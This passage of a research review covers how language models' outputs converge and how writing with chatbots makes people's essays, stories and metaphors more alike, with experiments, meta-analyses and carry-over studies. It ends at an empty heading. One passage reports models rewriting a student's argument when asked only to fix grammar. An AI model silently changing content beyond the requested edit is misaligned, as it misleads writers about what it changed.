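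When a single model answered the same question multiple times, its answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang, Chai and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions, they saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected answers from 43 of the original project's models and used a language model to identify what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, while the rest used many different rare images.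 Among answers from 15 other models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 81% mentioned a river and 14% mentioned weaving.

So the answers had one dominant image, although the flat plot had made them look like two groups. This makes Ana and Ben more likely to get the same image. If two images were equally common, they would get the same one half the time, but with a river in 90% of answers, both would get a river in 81% of cases. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

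Schaeffer and colleagues also question what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang, Chai and colleagues compared it with scores for answers to different questions, which are between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas about the same question typically scored about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this stricter comparison.

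Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. People have long compared time to a river, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Arguments in public debates

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' essays with people's. The human essays came from 195 New York Times debates, each on a contested question, for which invited writers had written 1,039 short essays in total. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. Another language model judged whether two essays made substantially the same main argument. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human checkers 93% of the time.

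Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

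The contrast would probably be smaller with ordinary people, because editors who invite several writers to a debate have reason to choose people who disagree. The 3.4% figure also comes from one representative argument per model, which leaves out the less common answers a model sometimes gives. But the gap is too wide for these two points to explain easily. It also appeared in 61 sets of longer essays from the Boston Review, where the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

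### Whether models are becoming more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) covers three years of model releases. On the uses test, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in a set of models that includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

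Other measures complicate this trend. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures, from meaning to punctuation. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_random is the average distance between randomly paired answers, D_inter the distance between different models' answers to the same question, and D_intra the distance between one model's answers to it. N is 1 if different models' answers are as alike as one model's own, and 0 if they are no more alike than random pairs. With embeddings, the three distances are 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, which gives an N of 0.91. With a measure of shared word sequences, N is only 0.34. The models give similar content in different words, so two users who compared their texts might not notice that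 they had received the same idea.

In five families of open models, the embedding distance between families fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, but a distance based on matching individual sentences rose by 9.6%. The sentence-based distance correlated better with human judgements of meaning (0.61 against 0.42). Whether different models appear to be converging therefore depends on the measure. There is clearer evidence that each model's own outputs have become more alike, since distances within a model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. This would narrow what users of one popular chatbot receive, even if rival chatbots became less alike.

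Qiu, Hu and colleagues mostly tested small models, which may behave differently from the large ones most people use. None of the comparisons in this section covers models released in the second half of 2026.

### Why the answers are alike

Wenger suspects that models give similar answers because they all train on roughly the same material from the internet, according to heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. This is plausible, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text, and none of these studies did so. Jiang, Chai and colleagues leave the cause open because companies keep their training details private.

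Models also learn from one another's output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. One version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another learned partly from text by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Such training can pass habits from one company's model to another's, but these cases don't show how much of the similarity between models it explains.

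The evidence about tuning is much better. Tuning turns a base model, which is trained only to continue text, into an assistant. Typically, developers first train the model to imitate example answers, then adjust it towards answers that raters prefer. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from Olmo 3 at each stage, on 15 tasks. The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to about 0.12 after tuning.

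Training on raters' preferences explained only part of the loss of variety. In the version that learned from two other models, imitation removed 62% of the original variety and preference tuning another 4%. In the version with more varied examples, imitation removed 38% and preference tuning 23%. Versions trained only by reinforcement kept 93% on average. Some of the loss was welcome because the lost answers were wrong. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss was in the variety of correct solutions.

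*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that imitation can make a model more varied, as well as less, if the model started out less varied than its examples. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that larger models are less varied than small ones only after tuning, and suggests that they fit narrow examples more closely.

Preference tuning can also make different models more alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues measured the embedding distance between two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at different stages of training. It fell from 0.252 after imitation to 0.172 after preference tuning. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule, but the drop fits a common explanation, that human raters prefer familiar text to novel text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias.

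Kim and colleagues offer indirect support for this explanation. They tested six automatic evaluators, several of which were trained on human preferences or designed to imitate them. All six gave higher scores to essays with common arguments than to essays with unique ones, in 59% to 75% of debates. A company that used such scores as rewards in training would push its model towards common arguments. But common arguments may also be better on average, and the study didn't determine whether the higher scores reflected commonness or quality.

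Sampling, the step that turns probabilities into an answer, can narrow the range further. At a temperature of T, an option with probability p gets a weight of p^(1/T). Suppose a model has an 80% chance of suggesting a river, 15% a thief and 5% a weaver. At a temperature of 0.5, the river's share rises to 96%. A common setting called top-p limits which options can be chosen. At 0.9, it keeps only the most likely options needed to reach a total of at least 90%, so the weaver never appears. Real models apply these rules to each word or part of a word, but the effect is similar.

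This effect follows from the arithmetic, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. But it can't be the main cause of the repetition that *Artificial Hivemind* found, because the researchers used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.9, which removes only unlikely options.

### Attempts to get more varied answers

Raising the temperature has a limited effect on a tuned model's choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked such models to choose evenly at random, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some questions, the most likely option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Even at a temperature of 2, the odds would exceed a thousand to one.

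Jiang, Chai and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a method that drops options far less likely than the most likely one. Near-identical answers became rarer, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human evaluations had never shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is little evidence against other remedies.

Rewording the request increases variety more. When Wenger and Kenett told their 2024 models to be imaginative, the average distance between answers on the uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.503. Adding a promise of $200 for the top score raised it to 0.576, well below the 0.738 between people's answers. An instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the increase may come from changing the instructions, regardless of their content.

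Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt on their 15 models. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images worked best, nearly tripling the number of directions in which the embeddings varied, from 44 to 120. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so much of the added variety may be in the wording rather than in the ideas.

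Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT-5.5 and 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is above the human figure. But a typical model covered only about half of the human writers' arguments, and many of the arguments it added matched none of theirs.

In a related method, verbalized sampling, a model gives several answers with a probability for each, and one is drawn at random. In tests on Llama 8B and GPT-4o, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling generally did no better than asking for many answers at once.

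Detailed personas did less to make the models' suggestions varied. Kim and colleagues gave each model a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography, then compared the supporting points it produced for different writers. Only 18.4% of the models' points were unique, compared with 41.0% of the writers' own points.

Combining the five models' varied essays widened the range more, covering 73.9% of the human arguments. The combined essays included 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by one person, so even this remedy works better for common arguments than for rare ones. A user would also have to consult five chatbots and ask each for many answers.

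### From similar suggestions to similar users

In all these studies the models answered on their own, so none of them shows that users became more alike. Similar suggestions homogenize people only if people adopt them. In the model from *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, a conformity level, λ, sets how far each writer adopts a shared chatbot's style. Two writers with the same λ keep a fraction 1 − λ of the difference between their preferred styles. They keep 90% of it when λ is 0.1 and 10% when λ is 0.9, however narrow the chatbot's range is. The paper also gives a reason why people may conform more than is good for the group. Each writer gains clarity and fluency by conforming, but other people share the loss when her distinctive style disappears. For real users, λ depends on what they do with suggestions they are free to ignore.

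## Experiments on writing and ideas while the assistant is in use

Researchers have had people write with and without an assistant to find out how far they follow suggestions they are free to ignore. The experiment that comes closest to measuring predictability dates from before chatbots. Arnold and colleagues asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the photographs, showed none for another four, and for the last four showed suggestions only when the software rated them fairly likely to be right. Different people used the three versions in different orders, so the effects of practice and of differences between the photographs should cancel out.

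Suggestions made the captions shorter and more predictable. Without them, the average caption had 14.6 words, 6.7 of which the keyboard would not have predicted. With suggestions always visible, the average caption had 13.9 words, about 5.6 of them unpredictable, and the predictable share rose from 55% to 61%. The drop of about one unpredictable word per caption is statistically clear (95% interval 0.7 to 1.6), but the rise of 0.4 predictable words may be chance. So the captions became more predictable mostly because people used fewer unpredictable words.

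Arnold and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A writer may replace her own word with a suggested one, or she may skip a word. For example, if she is about to type "green tennis court" and the keyboard offers "tennis", she may tap it and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions that people wrote without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered at least one such shortcut. "Red" and "white" were among the unpredictable words these shortcuts would most often have skipped. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

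The keyboard's language model was trained on image captions, so its suggestions probably suited the task better than an ordinary phone's would. Captions of the same photograph should become more alike if everyone drops the colours, but the study didn't compare different people's captions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, detail and speed, participants chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one without any 20 times.

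### The first experiments with language models

Researchers began comparing different people's texts once language models could supply whole sentences. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When the writer pressed a key, the model generated five possible continuations of the text.

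Essays on the same topic were more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT. The researchers summarized each essay as a list of key points and measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays that people wrote alone and 0.166 for those written with InstructGPT. With GPT-3 it was 0.158, which was not reliably different from writing alone. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested from either model, and each model supplied about a third of the text, so both had similar opportunities to influence the essays. But the five continuations InstructGPT offered resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, which fits the evidence that tuning narrows what a model suggests.

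The writers did not seem to change. The phrases they typed followed the same pattern of repetition in all three settings, and the extra repetition came from text InstructGPT supplied. If this were always true, homogenization would last only as long as people used the model's text.

But a model can also make stories more alike by supplying only a starting idea. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been able to use GPT-4.

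Raters judged the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful, meaning better suited to their readers and to publication. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while those who had scored high gained almost nothing. The stories also became more alike: on a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group's other stories rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five. These increases are roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range that Doshi and Hauser found among unaided stories. Offering five ideas instead of one improved the ratings but reduced the similarity only slightly.

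Anderson, Shah and Kreminski reported a similar result in 2024. They had people brainstorm with a language model and found that different users' ideas became more alike. Dong and Yakura (2026) cite this study in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*.

Individual stories can easily get better while the collection becomes more uniform. Suppose three writers have three different plots, which readers would rate 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. A chatbot offers each of them the same plot, which readers would rate 6. The first two writers take it and the third keeps her own. The average rating rises from 5 to 6 and no writer's rating falls, but readers now have two plots instead of three. None of the writers can see this loss by looking only at her own story. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers with access to GPT-4 did not even rate their own stories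 higher than writers without access rated theirs.

### Suggestions that favour one culture

When people adopt the same suggestions, how the model writes determines whom they come to resemble. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-4o, up to ten words long and shown in grey, each time they paused in typing.

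The model's most common suggestions for the first topic included pizza and sushi, and it often suggested Christmas for the festival, although the researchers had not told it to favour American answers. Indian participants relied on the suggestions more than Americans did, with the model supplying about 53% of the text in their essays, compared with 42% in the Americans' essays. Indian participants also edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts, and each suggestion they accepted saved them less time.

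With the suggestions, people within each country wrote more alike, and Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues read the essays and found that the change went beyond the choice of dish or holiday, with Indians describing their own food and festivals as an outsider might. In a preliminary test, the model adapted its suggestions once the text before the cursor mentioned something Indian, so the default suggestions matter most at the start of an essay.

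Agarwal and colleagues measured similarity by comparing every pair of essays on a topic, so the 24 Indians who wrote alone produced 1,104 pairs. One unusual writer affects 23 pairs on each topic, so the pairs provide much weaker evidence than 1,104 independent observations would. The effect on other Indian writers could be larger, because people in India who take paid online studies in English may already know American culture better than most Indians do.

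### How large the effect is

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines results from several studies into one average. It found an apparently large loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations, but that average came from only six results in four studies. One of the four compared people's stories with stories that language models had written on their own, so it didn't test how using an assistant affects people's writing. When Holzner and colleagues removed the most extreme result, the average loss fell to 0.66.

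The best current estimate is much smaller. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect. It held up when they varied the analysis, and publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, did not explain it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average at d = 0.334, where

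d = (average similarity with AI − average similarity without AI) / standard deviation

Suppose that similarity scores for unaided stories average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.06. An effect of this size would raise the average to 0.52. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 63% of assisted stories would score above the unaided average, compared with 50% of unaided ones. If one story were picked at random from each group, the assisted story would have the higher score 59% of the time, so a reader who saw only a few stories would hardly notice the difference.

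Gains in quality are about as modest. Holzner and colleagues estimate that people with AI outperform people without it by 0.27 standard deviations on creative tasks. A later meta-analysis of 44 studies, *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, reports a gain of 0.54 standard deviations but notes possible publication bias. The table shows each estimate as the chance that a random piece of assisted work scores higher than a random unaided one, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

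| What the studies measured | Source | Difference in standard deviations | Chance that assisted work scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to other people's work | de Rooij and Biskjaer | 0.33 | 59% |
| Loss of diversity | Holzner and colleagues | 0.86 | 73% |
| Creative performance | Holzner and colleagues | 0.27 | 58% |
| Creative performance | *Uneven Gains* | 0.54 | 65% |

The size of d also depends on what researchers treat as one observation. Suppose an assistant raises average similarity by 0.02. If each observation is the similarity between two stories, the standard deviation might be 0.10, which gives a d of 0.2. If each observation is one story's average similarity to all the others, the scores vary less. The standard deviation might then be 0.04, and the same change gives a d of 0.5. An average across studies that use different methods is therefore a more reliable guide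 to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect varied by task. De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies by task into idea generation, open-ended divergent thinking, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people look for solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in divergent thinking, where they might list unusual uses for a paperclip. The evidence for differences among the other three tasks was weak.

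One explanation is that people rely more on the software when a task demands a workable answer. Another is that a model has fewer sensible answers to choose from when the problem is narrow, so it gives more people the same one. The comparison can't separate these explanations. The studies also had different participants and software, so the type of task may not explain the difference.

Only a few of the 19 studies compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common, rather than running experiments. These also showed a small loss of variety. Most of the evidence concerns text, and the search for studies ended in early 2026. The main result supports the claim that what people produce with AI is more alike, which is narrower than De Rooij and Biskjaer's statement to Dolan that AI use can lead people "to think alike". A few of the studies also tested people on later tasks,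 which gives some evidence on whether the effect lasts after they stop using AI.

De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that an effect too subtle to see in one text becomes important when huge numbers of people use similar systems. Its importance therefore depends on how many people use them, but the experiments typically compare a group in which everybody had the assistant with a group in which nobody did. If 30% of a population uses the same assistant, 9% of all pairs of people consist of two users, and if 80% uses it, 64% do. Homogenization across a population may therefore be slight while adoption is low and grow quickly later.

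### Heavy use, light use and editing

People use chatbots in very different ways, which average effects don't show. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write less than 40% of their text or used it only for information and advice, and some refused to use it for writing at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

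The researchers embedded the essays and plotted them in two dimensions. Light users' essays were scattered among those written without AI, while heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area with no unaided essays. Heavy users were also 69% more likely than people without AI to take a neutral position on the question. They said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

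Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants who had it chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The differences between heavy users and the rest may therefore be partly due to differences in who chose to use the model heavily. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The evidence for clustering also comes from a picture, and the method used to produce it can make groups look tighter or further apart than they are.

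If heavy users' essays do occupy an area of their own, a collection split evenly between heavy users and unaided writers might be more varied than a collection from either group alone, because it would cover both areas. Variety would then fall only as unaided essays became rare. None of these experiments tested such mixtures.

To remove the problem of choice, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models made larger revisions than the students did and shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, whereas the students' small revisions shifted it in different directions. The models' general revisions cut pronoun use by 40% to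 60%, mostly by replacing personal accounts with impersonal argument.

Even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, the models often changed an essay's argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku added that the country would not be ready until the cars could be introduced efficiently enough to bring their full benefits. Nobody could reject an edit in this test, so it shows what happens when a writer accepts every change, whereas a student who read the new conclusion might well have restored the old one.

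### AI ideas and AI polishing

Dong and Yakura randomly assigned the kind of help people received, so their experiment is better evidence about how an assistant's role matters. In March 2026 they had 644 people write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or watching a terrible film, and briefly explain why each metaphor fitted. One group worked alone. Another received five metaphors from GPT-4o, with explanations, before writing. The third wrote their own metaphors and then received five suggested explanations.

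The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the centre of all the others that the same group wrote about the same experience. A higher number means less variety.

| Help from AI | Native English speakers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Ideas for metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations of the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made the metaphors clearly more alike, while AI explanations left them about as varied as those of people working alone. Without AI, people writing in a second language produced more varied metaphors than people writing in their first. This difference remained when the model only helped with explanations, but became too small to detect when it supplied ideas. Some second-language writers worked with the model in their own language and had it translate the result. Their metaphors were the most varied of those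 written with AI, but they chose to work this way, so the language may not be the cause.

The result for polishing follows partly from the design. Writers in the third group chose each metaphor before the model offered anything, so the model could hardly influence that choice. At most, its explanations for one metaphor could affect the next, or the prospect of help could change how hard people tried. The finding is still useful because it shows that people can protect their ideas by forming them before the model helps.

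Polishing made the wording more alike. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the measurement, similarity rose by 0.046 in the polishing group and 0.028 in the group with AI ideas, compared with people who worked alone. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so the complete answers give no evidence that polishing preserves more variety than AI ideas do. Van Nuenen likewise found that stories became more similar in style when language models rewrote them. Dong and Yakura's polishing left the metaphor alone, but Abdulhai and colleagues add that a model may also change the idea if it can edit the whole text.

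Dong and Yakura also had three language models answer the same questions, giving them personas based on the participants' age, education, first language and other details. At the usual settings, every set of answers from the models was less varied than every set from people, including people who had received AI ideas. The most varied model answers, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75% of the variety of answers from people working alone. So people seem to restore some variety when they choose among AI suggestions and adapt them, though a different model had supplied the participants' ideas.

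Giving users several different assistants might also help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that a varied set of AI personas can reduce homogenization when people develop ideas with AI. There is reason for caution, because models given personas based on real participants still produced less varied answers than people did. Asking for help later may be more reliable. Dong and Yakura cite an earlier finding by Qin and colleagues that people keep more of their original ideas if they think on their own before consulting a model.

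These experiments also used older models. Even the two from 2026 used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024. A newer model could suggest a wider range of ideas, or its suggestions could be so much better that people accept more of them.

### Whether better work is worth some sameness

If assistance makes the average story or metaphor better, some sameness is acceptable for a person who needs one good story. She gains from a better story and loses nothing if a stranger's resembles it. Sameness is a bigger problem when a group needs many different ideas, as when a city asks its residents how to improve its buses, because a thousand well-written proposals for the same change are little more useful than one.

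Dong and Yakura asked 351 people to score the metaphors from 0 to 100. For writers who were native English speakers, AI ideas raised scores for novelty and surprise by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 points near the top. For the other writers, scores improved only in about the lowest fifth. The best metaphors did not get worse, which partly supports the objection. But a company that wants one outstanding idea benefits less than the average suggests, particularly if its staff work in a second language.

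Writers' incentives also favour too much sameness. AI ideas raised both native and non-native speakers' scores for how apt and well explained their metaphors were. Polishing helped native speakers but did not reliably raise non-native speakers' scores, so non-native speakers have little personal reason to choose polishing, even though it preserves their more varied ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare this conflict between personal gain and shared loss to a social dilemma.

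None of these studies put a value on variety, so they don't show how large a gain in quality would make up for a loss of variety. They may also overstate the gain in quality once assistance is common. Doshi and Hauser's raters each read six randomly chosen stories, and Dong and Yakura's each read equal numbers of metaphors from the three groups. An assisted story might seem novel beside a few unaided ones but stale after thirty others like it. Researchers could test this by giving each rater a long series of stories from only one group.

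## What remains after weeks of use or when the assistant is taken away

When people write with an assistant, any similarity between their texts may come from the assistant alone, as it seems to have in Padmakumar and He's experiment. If the similarity remains when they write on their own, the people have changed, and the change may affect work they never show to a chatbot.

The best evidence on change over time comes from the few experiments that take the assistant away. Almost all studies of language models and creativity have used single, isolated tasks, according to *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity* (Sun et al., 2025).

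An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant for several weeks. Everyone would do a task unaided at the start and a new one unaided at the end. The researchers would compare different people's answers with one another. If A₁ and A₂ are the average similarity within the assistant group before and after, and N₁ and N₂ are the same for people who never had the assistant, then

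carry-over = (A₂ − A₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

The subtraction matters because the similarity of people's answers depends heavily on the task. People may think of much the same uses for a sponge but quite different uses for a brick, whether or not they have used a chatbot.

The experiment would also have to be large. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* puts the average effect during use at a third of a standard deviation, and whatever remains afterwards is probably smaller. If half the effect remained, researchers would need about 560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 2,250 if a quarter remained.

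### Five days with ChatGPT and a month without it

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) came closest to this design, but with only 61 university students, 31 randomly assigned to use ChatGPT and 30 to work alone. On each of seven days, the students spent three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object, such as a pen, and proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. The ChatGPT group could use the chatbot on days 2 to 6, and everyone worked unaided on days 1 and 7. About a month later, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without help. They produced 3,302 ideas and 427 product proposals in total.

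ChatGPT greatly improved the students' work while they had it. On day 6, students with ChatGPT scored 39.8 for the total novelty of the uses they proposed, compared with 14.8 for students working alone. On day 7, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its starting level once the chatbot was gone.

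The day-by-day tests support that conclusion less clearly. On day 7, former users' product proposals were still rated more useful (p = 0.021), and a month later their total novelty score for the sponge was higher (p = 0.038). One such result among eleven tests would not be surprising. But with about 30 students in each group, a difference had to be at least 0.7 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore makes a large lasting gain or loss unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

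The researchers measured similarity by embedding the answers and calculating the cosine between them. They also counted shared strings of more than two characters, and plotted the ideas on a two-dimensional map to see how much area each group covered. The table gives the results for the uses task, with students who always worked alone before the slash and the ChatGPT group after it.

| Measure | Day 1, unaided | Days 2–6, average | Day 7, unaided | One month, unaided |
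|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.51 | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.39 |
| Shared strings | 3.44 / 3.51 | 3.15 / 7.59 | 2.76 / 3.74 | 1.45 / 2.34 |
| Area on the map | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.15 |

By the formula above, ChatGPT raised similarity in meaning by about 0.14 during use. The carry-over was 0.04 on day 7. A month later it was 0.07, about half the effect during use. For the product proposals, which the students did not repeat at one month, the carry-over was 0.03 on day 7, about a quarter of the effect during use.

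These figures suggest that some of the similarity lasted, but the evidence is weak. An effect would be unlikely to grow during a month without the chatbot, so the difference between the two carry-over figures is probably noise. Each unaided test used a single object, and similarity among students who always worked alone ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day's object. The map also shows no narrowing on day 7, although Liu and colleagues write that the pattern continued.

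The one-month result may be less certain than it looks. Liu and colleagues report p ≤ 0.001 for the difference in meaning. But if their test treated every pair of answers as a separate observation, it has the same weakness as Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of essays, and the true uncertainty is much larger.

Text length is another possible explanation. Some encoders score longer texts as more similar, as Liu and Shu showed with Reddit comments, and longer answers also share more strings by chance. Students who had spent five days reading ChatGPT's full sentences might have started writing fuller answers themselves. That would be a lasting change in how they wrote, but their ideas could be as varied as before. Comparing only answers of similar length would help test this explanation.

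The researchers followed up only once, at about a month, so their experiment can't show whether the effect lasts any longer.

### Ready-made ideas and coaching

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested many more people over a much shorter time. Their two experiments had 1,100 participants in total. In one, 460 people listed creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. One group worked alone, another saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and a third saw seven strategies that GPT-4o based on a brainstorming checklist called SCAMPER. The strategies were meant to help people find their own ideas, as a coach would. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

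In this unaided round, people who had seen ready-made ideas did about as well as people who had always worked alone, and their ideas were about as varied. But people who had been coached had less original ideas than those who had always worked alone. Their individual lists were also less varied, and their ideas were more like one another's.

This may be because a strategy is easier to reuse than an idea. Advice to combine an object with something else applies to both a shoe and a bottle, while a clever use for a shoe is little help with a bottle. If everyone in a group learns the same few strategies, they may keep arriving at similar ideas after they stop using the coach.

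In the same experiment, Kumar and colleagues also measured how similar each person's unaided ideas were to that person's earlier ones, which is close to a measure of predictability. Coached people tended to repeat themselves more than people who had worked alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The finding that ready-made ideas leave no trace is weak evidence that homogenization fades, because people who saw the ideas were no more alike than people working alone even while they had the help. They seem to have ignored many of the suggestions, since their own ideas scored nearly half a point lower for originality than GPT-4o's on a five-point scale. Each person also saw a random seven ideas from a pool of 20, so two people with the same object would have had only two or three suggestions in common. This experiment therefore doesn't contradict the one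 by Liu and colleagues, in which students used ChatGPT for five days and did become more alike while using it.

There are also reasons to doubt the effect of coaching. Coached people were not noticeably more alike as a group while they had the strategies, only afterwards. Kumar and colleagues call this persistent homogenization, but only the narrowing of each person's list was present in both phases. They also measured the group's similarity by drawing seven ideas at random 150 times, and more draws make a difference look more certain without adding any people. The researchers acknowledge that coached participants had more to read and think about, so they may have been tired by the last round.

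Tiredness could also explain the results of the other experiment, in which 640 people looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". GPT-4o gave some participants the answer and gave others lists of associated words to guide them. On later problems without help, the guided group was 10.6 points less accurate than people who had never had help (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). The group given answers did not differ reliably from people who had never had help. Each problem has a single correct answer, so this task can't show whether people's ideas became more alike.

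Other kinds of coaching may work better. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared an assistant that asked people questions about their product ideas with one that took the lead. The questions led to more diverse ideas, and people's revised ideas were more varied than their original ones. A question about someone's own idea may build on what makes it different, instead of teaching everyone the same method as a fixed checklist does. But people revised these ideas with the assistant, so the study doesn't show that they would think more broadly alone.

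A small subset of the 19 studies in De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis tested people on new creative tasks after they had worked with AI, and on average their work remained more alike. The researchers told Dolan that this evidence is preliminary. The subset may include the experiments by Liu and Kumar, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of their results.

### Longer trials of chatbot use

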